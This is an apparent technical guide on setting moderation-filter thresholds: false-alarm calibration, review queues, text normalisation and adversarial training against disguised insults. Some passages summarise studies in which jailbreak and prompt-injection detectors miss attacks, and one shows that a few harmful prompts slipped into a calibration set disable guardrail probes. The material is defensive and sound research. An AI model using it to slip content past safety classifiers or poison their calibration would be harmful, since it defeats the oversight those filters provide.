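Suppose the platform scores 100 versions of each post, and each version of a benign post has a 0.1% chance of reaching the threshold. If these chances were independent, all 100 versions would stay below the threshold with probability $0.999^{100} = 0.905$, so the platform would block 9.5% of benign posts. Under the same assumptions, if it scored all 19,197 versions of a 100-character post within one character edit, it would block practically all benign posts of that length.

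The chances of a false alarm are not independent, because the versions of a post share nearly all their text. Almost every version of "see you at lunch" is as harmless as the original, while "you are all closers" is one edit from an insult. False alarms therefore tend to fall on the same few posts. The platform would block 0.1% of benign posts if they all fell on the same posts, and 10% if no post had more than one. The estimate of 9.5% is therefore close to the highest possible rate.

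Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. *TextSeal* (2026), a method that searches many stretches of a text for a hidden watermark, deals with it by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of searches. This correction works however closely the searches are related, but it is far too strict for a large edit set. To guarantee a wrongful-block rate of at most 1% with 19,197 versions, the platform would need a threshold so high that each version of a harmless post had only about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of reaching it. The platform would then probably miss many harmful posts.

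The number of versions alone is a poor guide to how often a filter will flag safe text. When Kumar and colleagues erased up to four tokens anywhere in a prompt, a typical safe prompt of 14 tokens had 1,471 versions, yet their DistilBERT filter flagged none of the 120 safe prompts. If each version had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, the filter would have flagged about 77% of those prompts.

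A platform can measure the rate directly:

1. Draw a random sample of recent posts, including posts that the current filter blocked.
2. Have people label the posts, and keep the benign ones.
3. Compute the worst-case score of each benign post, with the same classifier, edit set and search method that the platform will use on new posts.
4. Count the share of these scores that reach the threshold.

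The sample has to include blocked posts because some of them are benign, and leaving them out would make the measured rate too low. To choose a new threshold from these scores, the platform also has to finish each search instead of stopping once a score reaches the old threshold.

### The calibration rule

Given the worst-case scores of $n$ benign texts and a target wrongful-block rate $a$, the platform sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position

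$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. It then blocks a new post only if its worst-case score is above this value. With 999 benign texts and a target of 1%, $k$ is $1{,}000 \times 0.99 = 990$, so the platform uses the 990th smallest score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this rule for detecting unusual data of any kind.

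The rule works because, assuming no ties, a new benign post's score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the other 999. The new score is above the 990th smallest of the others only if it is among the top ten of all 1,000, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%.

Ties can only lower the rate, as long as the platform publishes posts whose score equals the calibrated value. To use the earlier rule, which blocks scores equal to the threshold, the platform can set $t$ just above that value. But too many ties make the filter useless, so the classifier must give graded scores. In erase-and-check, every worst-case score is 1 or 0. With Llama 2 as the filter, about 3% of safe prompts scored 1, so a target of 1% would put the calibrated value at 1. No score could exceed that, and the filter would block nothing.

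#### What the rule assumes

The benign calibration texts and future benign posts must come from the same source, like random draws from one large collection. The platform also must not have used the calibration texts to train the classifier or choose the edit set, because their scores would then probably be lower than those of new benign posts.

The rule achieves the target rate regardless of the classifier's quality, but with random scores it would catch only about 1% of harmful posts. Angelopoulos and Bates applied it with a target of 10% to a toxicity classifier's plain scores on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and the system caught 70% of toxic comments. The rule also works with scores from an incomplete search or with upper bounds, as long as the platform computes them the same way for the calibration texts and new posts.

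#### How many benign texts to use

The 1% is an average over possible samples of calibration texts. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the true rate across samples. With 999 texts, the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of samples. With 9,999 texts, the range narrows to 0.84% to 1.17%. A platform that wants more certainty from 999 texts can use the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th, which keeps the true rate at or below 1% for about 97% of samples.

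A target of 1% requires at least 99 benign texts, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. With the minimum number, the calibrated threshold is the highest benign score, so it depends heavily on one text. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-written ideas, uses a threshold only if at least 25 of the calibration texts are expected to exceed it, which requires 2,500 benign texts for a 1% target.

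Some systems always use the highest benign score as their threshold, without choosing a target false-alarm rate. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of software that detects computer intrusions, points out that the false-alarm rate is then $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of benign scores, so it depends only on how much data the developers happened to collect. In one case, using less of the same day's data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464.

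According to the audit, when a score is the maximum over many time windows, a threshold set on a short period may not suit a longer one. Worst-case scores have a similar problem with post length. A 200-character post has about twice as many single-character edits as a 100-character post, so a threshold calibrated on short posts may wrongly block too many long ones. The platform can calibrate separately for several length ranges, and it should recalibrate whenever it changes the edit set.

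#### Limiting misses instead

A similar rule can limit the miss rate. With 999 unedited harmful texts and a target miss rate of 10%, the platform sets the threshold at the 100th smallest of their *plain* scores and blocks every post whose worst-case score is at or above it. A new harmful text from the same source has at most a 10% chance of a plain score below the threshold. If its plain score is at or above the threshold, worst-case scoring guarantees that the platform blocks the text and every edited form of it that the edit set can undo. One threshold may not meet both a target for misses and a target for wrongful blocks.

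### Comparing the scores at the same wrongful-block rate

Suppose a platform receives one million posts, 1% of them harmful. With its current threshold of 0.70, the plain score wrongly blocks 1% of the 990,000 benign posts. It catches 90% of the 10,000 harmful posts if nobody edits them, but only 50% if everyone does. At the same threshold, worst-case scoring wrongly blocks 6% of benign posts and catches 90% of harmful ones, edited or not. If the threshold is reset so that worst-case scoring wrongly blocks 1% of benign posts, it catches 75% of harmful ones, whether or not they are edited.

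| Rule | Benign posts wrongly blocked | Misses if no harmful post is edited | Misses if every harmful post is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 9,900 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Worst-case score, old threshold | 59,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst-case score, recalibrated | 9,900 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

A fair comparison of the two scores sets each threshold so that 1% of benign posts are wrongly blocked, then counts the harmful posts missed. Comparing them at the old threshold is misleading because worst-case scoring misses fewer edited posts there but wrongly blocks six times as many benign ones. Lowering the threshold for the plain score would also have caught more harmful posts.

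Let $q$ be the share of harmful posts that people edit. The plain score misses 10% of the unedited posts and 50% of the edited ones, so its overall miss rate is

$$0.10(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.10 + 0.40q.$$

The recalibrated worst-case score always misses 25% of harmful posts. It is better when $0.10 + 0.40q > 0.25$, which means that people edit more than 37.5% of harmful posts ($q > 0.375$). At exactly 37.5%, both rules miss 2,500 posts.

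More generally, let $L$ be the recall that worst-case scoring loses on unedited posts, and $G$ the recall it gains on edited ones. The break-even share is

$$q^* = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

In the example, $L$ is 15 percentage points and $G$ is 25, which again gives a break-even share of 37.5%. This result is sensitive to errors in measuring recall. If the platform estimated the 75% recall from 200 harmful posts, the margin of error would be about six points either way. A true recall of 81% would lower the break-even share to 22.5%, and 69% would raise it to 52.5%.

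In the messages that Wang and colleagues collected, the number that people had altered was only about 8% of the number that were toxic. If 8% of harmful posts on the invented platform were edited, the plain score would miss about 1,300 posts and the recalibrated worst-case score would miss about 2,500. But the share of edited posts can grow as people learn that edits work, so the platform should keep measuring it, counting only edits that its edit set can undo.

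The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common summary of a classifier's quality, can hide such differences. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks, but it caught only 11.4% of them at a wrongful-block rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them, because their scores were tightly clustered just below the first threshold. With a target wrongful-block rate of 1%, no detector that read a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families, even though average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

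The platform could also combine the two scores. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that identifies the best possible rule for a fixed rate of one kind of error. For moderation, that rule would rank posts by how many times more likely each is to appear among harmful posts than among benign ones. Neither the plain nor the worst-case score measures this ratio exactly. A small model trained on both scores might come closer, and the platform could calibrate its output in the same way.

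### Unequal costs, categories and groups

A platform may consider a missed threat much worse than a wrongly blocked compliment. In the invented example, keeping the old threshold for worst-case scoring instead of recalibrating would prevent 1,500 misses but wrongly block another 49,500 posts. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a wrongful block.

The same figures show that a worst-case score isn't a probability of harm. Of the 51,000 posts whose scores fall between the two thresholds, only 1,500 (2.9%) are harmful, although all have a worst-case score of at least 0.70. Even plain scores can be unreliable as probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared safety filters' probabilities with how often the filters were right under jailbreak attacks, and found the probabilities generally less accurate for users'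 prompts than for chatbots' responses. To apply a cost ratio, a platform should therefore estimate a post's probability of harm as the share of labelled posts in its score range that are harmful.

#### Thresholds for each category

Threats, insults and spam need different thresholds because mistakes in each category have different consequences and because the classifier scores each category differently. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, tested this on a Korean hate speech collection with nine categories. They set a minimum precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. A shared threshold of 0.5 met a target of 90% but missed targets of 95% and 97.5%.

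Choosing the thresholds together can also catch more harmful texts. With a precision target of 95%, a method that chose the best threshold for each category in turn caught 48.8% of them. The researchers' own method, which adjusted all nine thresholds at once, caught up to 85.1% and took only a few seconds.

False alarms accumulate across categories just as they do across edits, because the platform blocks a post if any category's score is too high. Thirteen categories with a wrongful-block rate of 1% each could together block up to 13% of benign posts. To keep the total within 1%, the platform can divide that 1% among the categories, either equally or with a larger share for threats than for mild insults. An equal split gives each category about 0.08%, and calibrating a threshold at that rate requires at least 1,299 benign texts. The platform can instead convert each category's score to its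 rank among benign texts, take the highest rank for each post, and calibrate that single number on a second set of benign texts.

#### Groups of users

An average rate of 1% can hide a much higher rate for some users. A forum about ducks might contribute 2% of a platform's posts and have 30% of them blocked, even with an overall rate of 1%. *NormDetect* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, makes the same point about sections of a website, such as news, reviews and recipes, and checks each threshold on a separate set of human writing. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating separately for each group when every group should have the same error rate.

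If the platform can't tell which group a post belongs to, it can calculate a threshold for each group and use the highest for everyone. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) takes this approach to detecting watermarked text. In one test, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on one kind of innocent text flagged 4.7% of human writing, so the paper calculates thresholds for four kinds of innocent text and uses the highest. This protects every group, but the filter misses more of the texts it is meant to catch.

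### Sending borderline posts to moderators

A platform can use two thresholds, blocking posts that score above the higher one, publishing those that score below the lower one and sending the rest to moderators. In research on classifiers that can abstain, coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Widening the gap between the thresholds lowers coverage, and should lower selective risk if the gap contains the posts the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

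On the invented platform, the old and recalibrated thresholds for the worst-case score could mark the two ends of the band. Moderators would review 51,000 posts, or 5.1% of the total, of which 1,500 would be harmful. At one minute per post, this would take 106 people working eight hours. If the moderators made no mistakes, the platform would miss only 1,000 harmful posts and wrongly block 9,900 benign ones.

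The platform could instead automatically block only posts whose *plain* score is at least 0.70, and send a post to review if only its worst-case score reaches that level. Moderators would have about as much work, but would see the posts for which the edits make a difference. "You are all closers" and "you are all lozers" would both go to a moderator, who could recognize the first as a compliment and block the second.

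Review at this scale is difficult even with plain scores. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful, and any threshold on the classifiers' scores that caught most of the hateful tweets also flagged many others. The classifiers were more useful for deciding what moderators should read first, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. A simulation ranked tweets by combining the hate score with early engagement, so that moderators saw widely read tweets sooner. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, reviewing the highest-ranked tweets prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate.

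The amount of human review needed varies with the language and the classifier. *HateDay* (2024) found that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets, and that reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. For Nigerian tweets, *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that reviewing 1%, or about 9,200 tweets a day, was enough to catch 60% of the hateful ones.

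#### Flooding the review queue

Worst-case scoring can flag posts that break no rule, which makes a review queue easier to flood. Someone could fill the queue with harmless sentences that are one letter away from an insult. Real insults would then wait longer, and moderators would have less time for each decision. Reviewing more posts also exposes moderators to more abuse, which burdens their mental health. *HateBuffer* (2025) modifies the hateful text they see to reduce this burden.

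A platform can limit the damage by capping how many posts from one account enter the queue at a time, grouping identical posts so that one decision covers them all, and reviewing widely read posts first. It also needs a rule for when the queue is full. Publishing all the waiting posts would let attackers get harmful posts through by flooding the queue, while holding them all would delay thousands of innocent posts. A compromise is to hold only posts that score above the recalibrated threshold and publish the rest until the moderators catch up.

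### When calibration fails

Editing harmful posts affects the miss rate, which the rule for wrongful blocks doesn't control. It doesn't affect the calibrated wrongful-block rate, which depends only on benign posts. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a chatbot reads. With each threshold fixed to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack.

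A fourth detector, a general language model asked to judge the texts, missed 80.5% of the attacks that hid an unwanted but harmless-sounding instruction in a document. It usually scored these attacks higher than benign documents, with an AUROC of 0.909. The threshold was too high for this type of text, since only 0.1% of the benign documents reached it. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but the platform would have needed labelled examples of the new attack to know that.

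Biswas also emphasizes that the three original detectors were nearly certain that the missed attacks were harmless, with an average benign confidence of at least 0.99. Such high confidence is largely expected, because the detectors' thresholds were all 0.028 or lower, so every missed attack had a benign confidence above 0.97. A review band covering scores from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore have contained none of the missed attacks. A platform should set the band by the share of posts it can review, not by which scores look uncertain.

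#### Changes in benign text

A threshold no longer gives the intended wrongful-block rate when new benign posts differ from the calibration texts. Biswas's three detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of benign prompts that contained words common in attacks, instead of the intended 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% rate on prompts from a curated collection. On benign prompts from real users, one detector wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it monitored. Calibrating on real users' prompts brought the rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but for one of the models, the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% had depended partly on a threshold that was too low.

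A threshold that produces no false alarms on the calibration texts may still produce many on new ones. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested text-similarity filters for AI agents, using thresholds that produced no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On 192 new legitimate replies from each model, with different request templates and source formats, the filters flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other.

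If the change is gradual, the platform can recalibrate regularly on recent benign posts. Deliberate changes to benign text are harder to handle, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that they invalidate the ordinary guarantee. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) restores the guarantee by calibrating on the highest score that any allowed change could produce. A platform whose worst-case score already covers $r$ edits would then calibrate on the highest score within $2r$ edits of each benign text, which would raise the threshold and cause more misses. Most platforms probably don't need this protection, since few people try to get innocent posts blocked.

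#### Model updates and contaminated samples

Updating the model can also move the scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. They set thresholds for a 1% wrongful-block rate, then replaced the language model with a newer or retrained version. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Testing only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem, because it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main tests. Scoring stored benign prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases tested, without new labels.

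The stored texts have to be benign, however. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 with the harmful prompts that scored highest, and the recalibrated classifiers then caught no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts. So few are enough because, with 999 texts and a target of 1%, only nine scores lie above the calibrated value. Ten harmful texts with very high scores would therefore raise that value to the level of the harmful texts' scores. On a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, an unlabelled sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them by chance. People therefore need to check the calibration texts, especially those with the highest scores, and the platform should restrict who can add to the set.

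## Cleaning the text, retraining and averaging as alternatives

Worst-case scoring takes many classifier runs per post and usually needs a higher threshold to limit wrongful blocks. A platform can also clean up the spelling before scoring a post, train the classifier on disguised text, or average the scores of several versions instead of taking the highest. Cleaning and training add much less computation per post, and both can make a later worst-case search smaller or more accurate.

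### Cleaning the text before scoring

Normalisation converts many spellings of a text to one standard form. A simple cleaner might replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters, delete invisible characters and join letters separated by dots. The classifier then gives "l.o.s.e.r.s" and "losers" the same score.

Let $c(x)$ be the cleaned form of a post $x$. The classifier scores only $c(x)$, so an edit that the cleaner fully undoes can't change the score. The platform can leave such edits out of the edit set and search only around the cleaned post:

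$$W_c(y) = \max_{x' \in N(c(y))} s(x').$$

The earlier guarantee still holds in a slightly different form. If someone edits $x$ into $y$, the platform blocks $y$ as long as the cleaned original $c(x)$ lies in $N(c(y))$ and scores at least $t$.

Cleaning can greatly reduce the number of texts to check. Suppose someone posts "you are all l.o.z.e.r.s", with a Cyrillic "о" in "you". The post is seven edits from "you are all losers": five dots, the Cyrillic letter and the "z". More than $10^{19}$ texts lie within seven edits of the post, even counting only substitutions from an alphabet of 96 characters. Cleaning removes six of the edits and leaves "you are all lozers", which has 981 versions within one edit, counting itself, if the alphabet is just the lowercase letters and the space.

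Cleaning also shrinks the alphabet. If it leaves only lowercase letters and spaces, a 100-character post has at most 5,328 versions within one edit, compared with 19,197 for the larger alphabet.

#### Two cleaning rules on Facebook

Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, tested cleaning on a classifier for engagement bait, Facebook posts that ask readers for likes or comments. They listed ten kinds of disguise and wrote two rules that deal with five of them. One removes a character repeated between the letters of a word. The other replaces look-alikes, using a public Unicode table and a list of 38 character combinations that resemble a single letter, such as "()" for "o". The rules don't cover swapped letters, neighbouring keys, stray spaces, stray punctuation, or repeated and missing vowels.

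The researchers disguised every word of three or more characters in the test posts, choosing among the ten kinds of disguise at random. The table shows the AUROC for BERT and for FastText, an older method that represents words by the letter sequences they contain.

| Classifier | Original posts | Disguised posts | Disguised posts, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
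| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| FastText, with half its training posts disguised | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.750 |

Cleaning recovered about three quarters of what FastText had lost and just over a third of what BERT had lost. It changed AUROC on undisguised posts by no more than 0.002. The researchers cleaned the training posts as well, so the classifiers learned from the same kind of text they later scored.

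These results show how well the rules work on known disguises, since the researchers tested the same ten kinds they had listed. A new combination of characters that resembles a letter will get past the second rule until someone adds it to the list. AUROC also doesn't show how many posts the classifier would miss at a particular threshold.

For the five remaining disguises, the same study tried giving similarly spelled words similar numerical representations. With both cleaning rules, this classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.704 to 0.673 on disguised posts. FastText with cleaning still did better on those posts, at 0.751, because it had a higher AUROC on undisguised posts. A small drop under attack alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier is the best choice.

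#### When a spelling has several possible meanings

Cleaning works well when a disguise has only one plausible reading. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary words that are one character away from "like", including "bike", "live" and "lime". Changing "lime" to "like" will damage recipes, but leaving it alone will miss a disguised request for likes. Worst-case scoring can try both words, though it may block the recipe.

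Stronger cleaning merges more words that should stay separate. For example, sorting each word's letters alphabetically would undo every letter swap, but it would also merge anagrams. In the English word list that the researchers checked, 67% of the 466,551 entries are anagrams of at least one other entry.

Correction can also hide harm that the classifier would otherwise have found. In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) tested two ordinary spelling correctors on Chinese social media posts. Chinese is hard to correct because it has tens of thousands of characters, most with a meaning of their own, and no spaces between words. On undisguised posts, an abuse classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 84% with one corrector and 85% with the other. The researchers found that the correctors had treated some toxic words as spelling errors and changed them.

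A platform can keep such corrections from hiding harm by scoring the post before and after cleaning and using the higher score. This is worst-case scoring with an edit set of two versions, and it takes one extra classifier run.

#### A corrector trained on disguises

*TextShield* also describes a better corrector, built like a translation system. For each task, the corrector learned from 2 million pairs of disguised and original sentences. The classifier that follows uses each character's appearance and pronunciation as well as its meaning, so it can recognize some disguises the corrector misses.

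One example is a comment that calls a novelist an idiot and the novel rubbish. An ordinary classifier gave the disguised version a 71.3% probability of being normal. The corrector restored the word for "idiot" but left a wrong character in the word for "rubbish", and the text then scored 74.2% toxic. With the appearance and pronunciation features, it scored 98.2% toxic.

The table gives the results for abuse. The third column covers real social media posts, all abusive and disguised with up to three alterations. The last column shows how often an attack program evaded detection by altering up to four words, when it could query the complete system, including any corrector.

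| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary posts | Disguised abusive posts caught | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.0% | 86.0% |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 84% | 50.6% | 83.0% |
| *TextShield*'s corrector only | 87% | 86.9% | 37.5% |
| Complete *TextShield* | 88% | 92.0% | 21.9% |

The trained corrector was far more useful than the ordinary one, but it still missed many alterations. In the real disguised posts, it repaired more than 60% of the inserted characters but fewer than 20% of the sound-alike characters in the abusive posts. Repairing one or two of the altered words was often enough for the classifier to label a post correctly. Chinese words written in Latin letters and then misspelt were harder to repair, since the training pairs couldn't include every such variation.

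The approach also worked in English, without the pronunciation features. On film reviews, it reduced the attack's success rate from 88.0% to 26.5%.

Look-alike characters, invisible characters and repeated separators are good candidates for cleaning, as long as the platform makes exceptions for languages that normally use some of them. For a misspelling that could stand for several words, a small worst-case search over those words is safer than a single guess. Bhalerao and colleagues also raise the ethical concern that people sometimes disguise text to protect themselves from surveillance, and that tools that undo the disguise can expose them.

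### Training the classifier on disguised text

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to recognize disguised texts directly:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary labelled texts.
2. Run an attack program on those texts to find edits that make the classifier give the wrong label.
3. Add the edited texts to the training data, with the labels of the originals.
4. Train the classifier again on the combined data.

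If $\ell$ measures the classifier's error on one text, the second round of training minimizes

$$\sum_i \bigl[\ell(s(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\ell(s(x_i'), y_i)\bigr],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of the text $x_i$, $x_i'$ is its edited version and $\lambda$ sets how much the edited texts count. All the extra work happens before the classifier goes into use. Each new post still takes only one run.

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, used adversarial training against their own attack program, ToxicTrap. ToxicTrap misspells words in a toxic text or replaces them with similar ones until the classifier labels the text benign. In one case, changing "idiot" to a cruder insult in "The village idiot" lowered the toxicity score from 92.83% to 0.066%. After adversarial training, the edited phrase scored 86.84%.

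The table shows how often ToxicTrap succeeded before and after training. Recall is measured on unedited texts and averaged across each classifier's possible labels.

| Texts | Edits added in training | ToxicTrap attacks that succeeded | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | None | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| Tweets | ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 72.3% |
| Tweets | Five other attacks | 6.1% | 64.1% |
| Wikipedia comments | None | 99.3% | 79.4% |
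| Wikipedia comments | ToxicTrap | 60.3% | 81.1% |

For tweets, training on five attacks other than ToxicTrap gave the best protection against ToxicTrap. But those attacks also misspell words or replace them with synonyms, so ToxicTrap's edits were not entirely new to the classifier. Recall fell, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.935 to 0.932, so the classification threshold may explain part of the loss.

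Adversarial training worked much less well on Wikipedia comments. ToxicTrap still succeeded in 60.3% of cases, although it had to query the classifier about twice as often and change twice as large a share of the words. Adversarial training also did little in the Facebook study. FastText trained with half of its posts disguised had an AUROC of 0.649 on disguised posts, compared with 0.751 for the version that used cleaning.

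Adversarial training also gives no guarantee. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with keyboard typos, the adversarially trained classifier was still vulnerable to typos that the training attack had missed.

#### Why benign texts need the same edits

Bespalov and colleagues edited only toxic texts and did not report a wrongful-block rate. If every misspelt text in the training data is harmful, the classifier can reduce its error by treating misspelling as a sign of harm, which would fail badly on a real platform.

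Suppose a platform receives one million posts, of which 10,000 are harmful, and people have disguised 800 of the harmful ones with misspellings. If 2% of the 990,000 benign posts contain typing errors, that is 19,800 posts. Only about 4% of the misspelt posts are harmful, so if a classifier blocked every misspelt post, nearly all the posts it blocked for misspelling would be benign.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar problem with languages. The training data for an early version of its filter for chatbot prompts included translations of only the harmful examples. The filter learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

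They now translate harmful prompts together with their benign counterparts. They also add disguises, such as look-alike characters and unusual spacing, to both harmful and benign prompts. The classifier then can't use the script or spelling to predict the label, so it has to rely on the meaning.

The platform also has to check that each text's label is still correct after the edit. One of the attacks that Bespalov and colleagues used for training replaced a slur with "curious", which left an odd but harmless sentence. Labelling such sentences toxic would teach the classifier to block harmless posts. The same would happen if an attack changed "you are all losers" to "you are all closers" and the new sentence kept the harmful label.

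Adversarial training is preferable to worst-case scoring when the platform can run the classifier only once per post, or when people replace words so freely that no short list covers the possibilities. Adversarial training also helps when done before worst-case scoring, because a classifier that already recognizes "lozers" doesn't need a search to find "losers".

### Averaging and voting

In worst-case scoring, a single version of a post determines the outcome. Other defences also score several versions but average the results or take a vote. Some of these, such as random deletion, have a proof of robustness, while the evidence for others is mainly experimental.

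Suppose the invented classifier, with its threshold of 0.70, scores "you are all mosers" and four edited versions.

| Version | Harm score |
|---|---|
| you are all mosers (as posted) | 0.35 |
| you are all losers | 0.88 |
| you are all posers | 0.58 |
| you are all mowers | 0.05 |
| you are all movers | 0.04 |

The maximum is 0.88, so worst-case scoring blocks the post. The mean is 0.38, and only one version in five reaches the threshold, so averaging and majority voting both publish it. Only worst-case scoring is right if the author meant "losers", but if the author meant "movers", it blocks an innocent post because of a single version, and the other two rules are right.

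Even with a lower threshold, the mean would be a poor way to find one revealing version in a large edit set. Here, the score for "losers" adds 0.18 to the mean, but it would add less than 0.001 if the platform scored all 981 versions of "you are all lozers". Averaging works when most versions make the harm clear, but one such version is enough if the platform uses the maximum.

#### Filling in hidden words

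*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) creates versions of a text that are more likely to preserve its meaning. It makes 11 copies of the text and hides a random 30% of the words in each. A language model fills the gaps with words that fit the context, which removes the attacker's edits from some of the copies. A classifier then scores every copy.

The researchers compared three ways of combining the results. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 news stories that the system assigned to the right topic, before and after attacks that misspelt words or replaced them with synonyms.

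| Method | No attack | Misspellings | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.9% | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| Mean score | 96.3% | 68.9% | 53.5% |
| Majority vote, reporting each label's share | 95.9% | 79.2% | 69.3% |
| Majority vote, reporting only the winner | 95.7% | 87.8% | 84.0% |

The paper calls the last method "naive max", but it takes a majority vote rather than the highest harm score. It picks the same winner as the method above it when given the same votes, so its better results probably come from giving the attack less information. The attack programs choose which words to change based on how the scores respond, and an output of 0 or 1 provides very little information about that.

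An attacker who chooses words differently might be much more successful. However, a moderation platform usually doesn't need to show users its scores, so it can hide them whichever rule it uses. The experiments also covered only news topics and film reviews, in which many words usually indicate the same label. Voting could do worse on short insults, where the language model might replace the only harmful word.

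#### Averaging reworded posts

Chai and colleagues use versions that differ even more from the original. They ask a language model to reword the post without changing its meaning, telling it that the post may contain misspellings, replaced words or rephrased sentences. The classifier scores the post and its rewordings, and the platform compares the mean score with a threshold. This can expose disguises that no small edit set covers, such as a death threat worded as "I would love to send you to heaven today".

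They also prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct decision. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score lies a distance $\delta$ from the threshold on the correct side, and there are $N$ rewordings, the chance is at least

$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is 80% for four rewordings and 91% for ten. But the formula assumes that the scores are independent, although they all come from rewordings of one post. If each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the bound would never exceed 50%, however many rewordings the platform used. The formula also assumes that the post itself has the same expected score as its rewordings, even if an attacker chose its wording to score low. The bound is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that holds for every allowed edit.

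The table directly compares cleaning, retraining and averaging by showing how often four attacks succeeded against detectors of rumours on Twitter. In the cleaning column, a language model tried to remove the attacker's changes before BERT classified the tweet.

| What the attack changes | BERT alone | Adversarial training | Cleaning | Averaging | Averaging with five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
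| Characters | 56.9% | 50.6% | 19.4% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| Words | 58.3% | 48.7% | 21.0% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Sentences | 43.6% | 39.7% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| Several of these | 75.0% | 63.4% | 34.5% | 31.9% | 19.7% |

Cleaning and averaging both did far better than adversarial training. With a single classifier, averaging was slightly better than cleaning against three of the four attacks and worse against the other. So much of the benefit may come from having a language model rewrite the text rather than from averaging the scores. Using five different classifiers helped against every attack, presumably because they made different mistakes.

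The researchers' complete detector, ARHOCD, also weights some scores more than others. It starts by giving less weight to versions on which the five classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose scores vary widely between versions with the same meaning. A small neural network then adjusts the weights using labelled examples. ARHOCD trains this network and the classifiers in turn on separate sets of ordinary and attacked texts, so that the network doesn't learn to give a classifier more weight merely because it has memorized its training data.

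An attack that was not used in ARHOCD's training succeeded against it 13.2% of the time. The rate was 14.2% against the best competing method, which cleaned the text and used the same five classifiers. Replacing ARHOCD's weights with an earlier weighting method raised the attack's success rate to 15.3%, so the complicated weighting helped only a little. With ten rewordings, the detector would need 55 classifier runs per post, plus a language model to write them. The researchers chose Llama, an openly available model, because many others refuse to handle harmful text.

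Averaging the scores is better than taking the maximum when the versions are few and faithful to the original, or when one unreliable score could cause a wrongful block. A small worst-case search is better at catching an insult that depends on one misspelt word.

### Combining the methods

A platform can combine these methods in an order that leaves as little as possible for the expensive search:

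1. **Clean the text.** Undo disguises that have only one plausible reading, such as look-alike letters and repeated separators. Keep the original post as well, in case the cleaner makes a mistake.
2. **Train on both labels.** Clean the training texts in the same way, then add misspellings and other remaining disguises to both harmful and benign examples. Remove edited examples whose meaning no longer matches their label.
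3. **Take the worst case over a small edit set.** Score the original post, the cleaned post and the plausible readings of any words that are still unclear, and use the highest score.

For "you are all l.o.z.e.r.s", the first step removes the dots. The retrained classifier may then recognize "lozers" and block the post immediately. If it doesn't, the platform can try the few dictionary words that are one edit away, including "losers".

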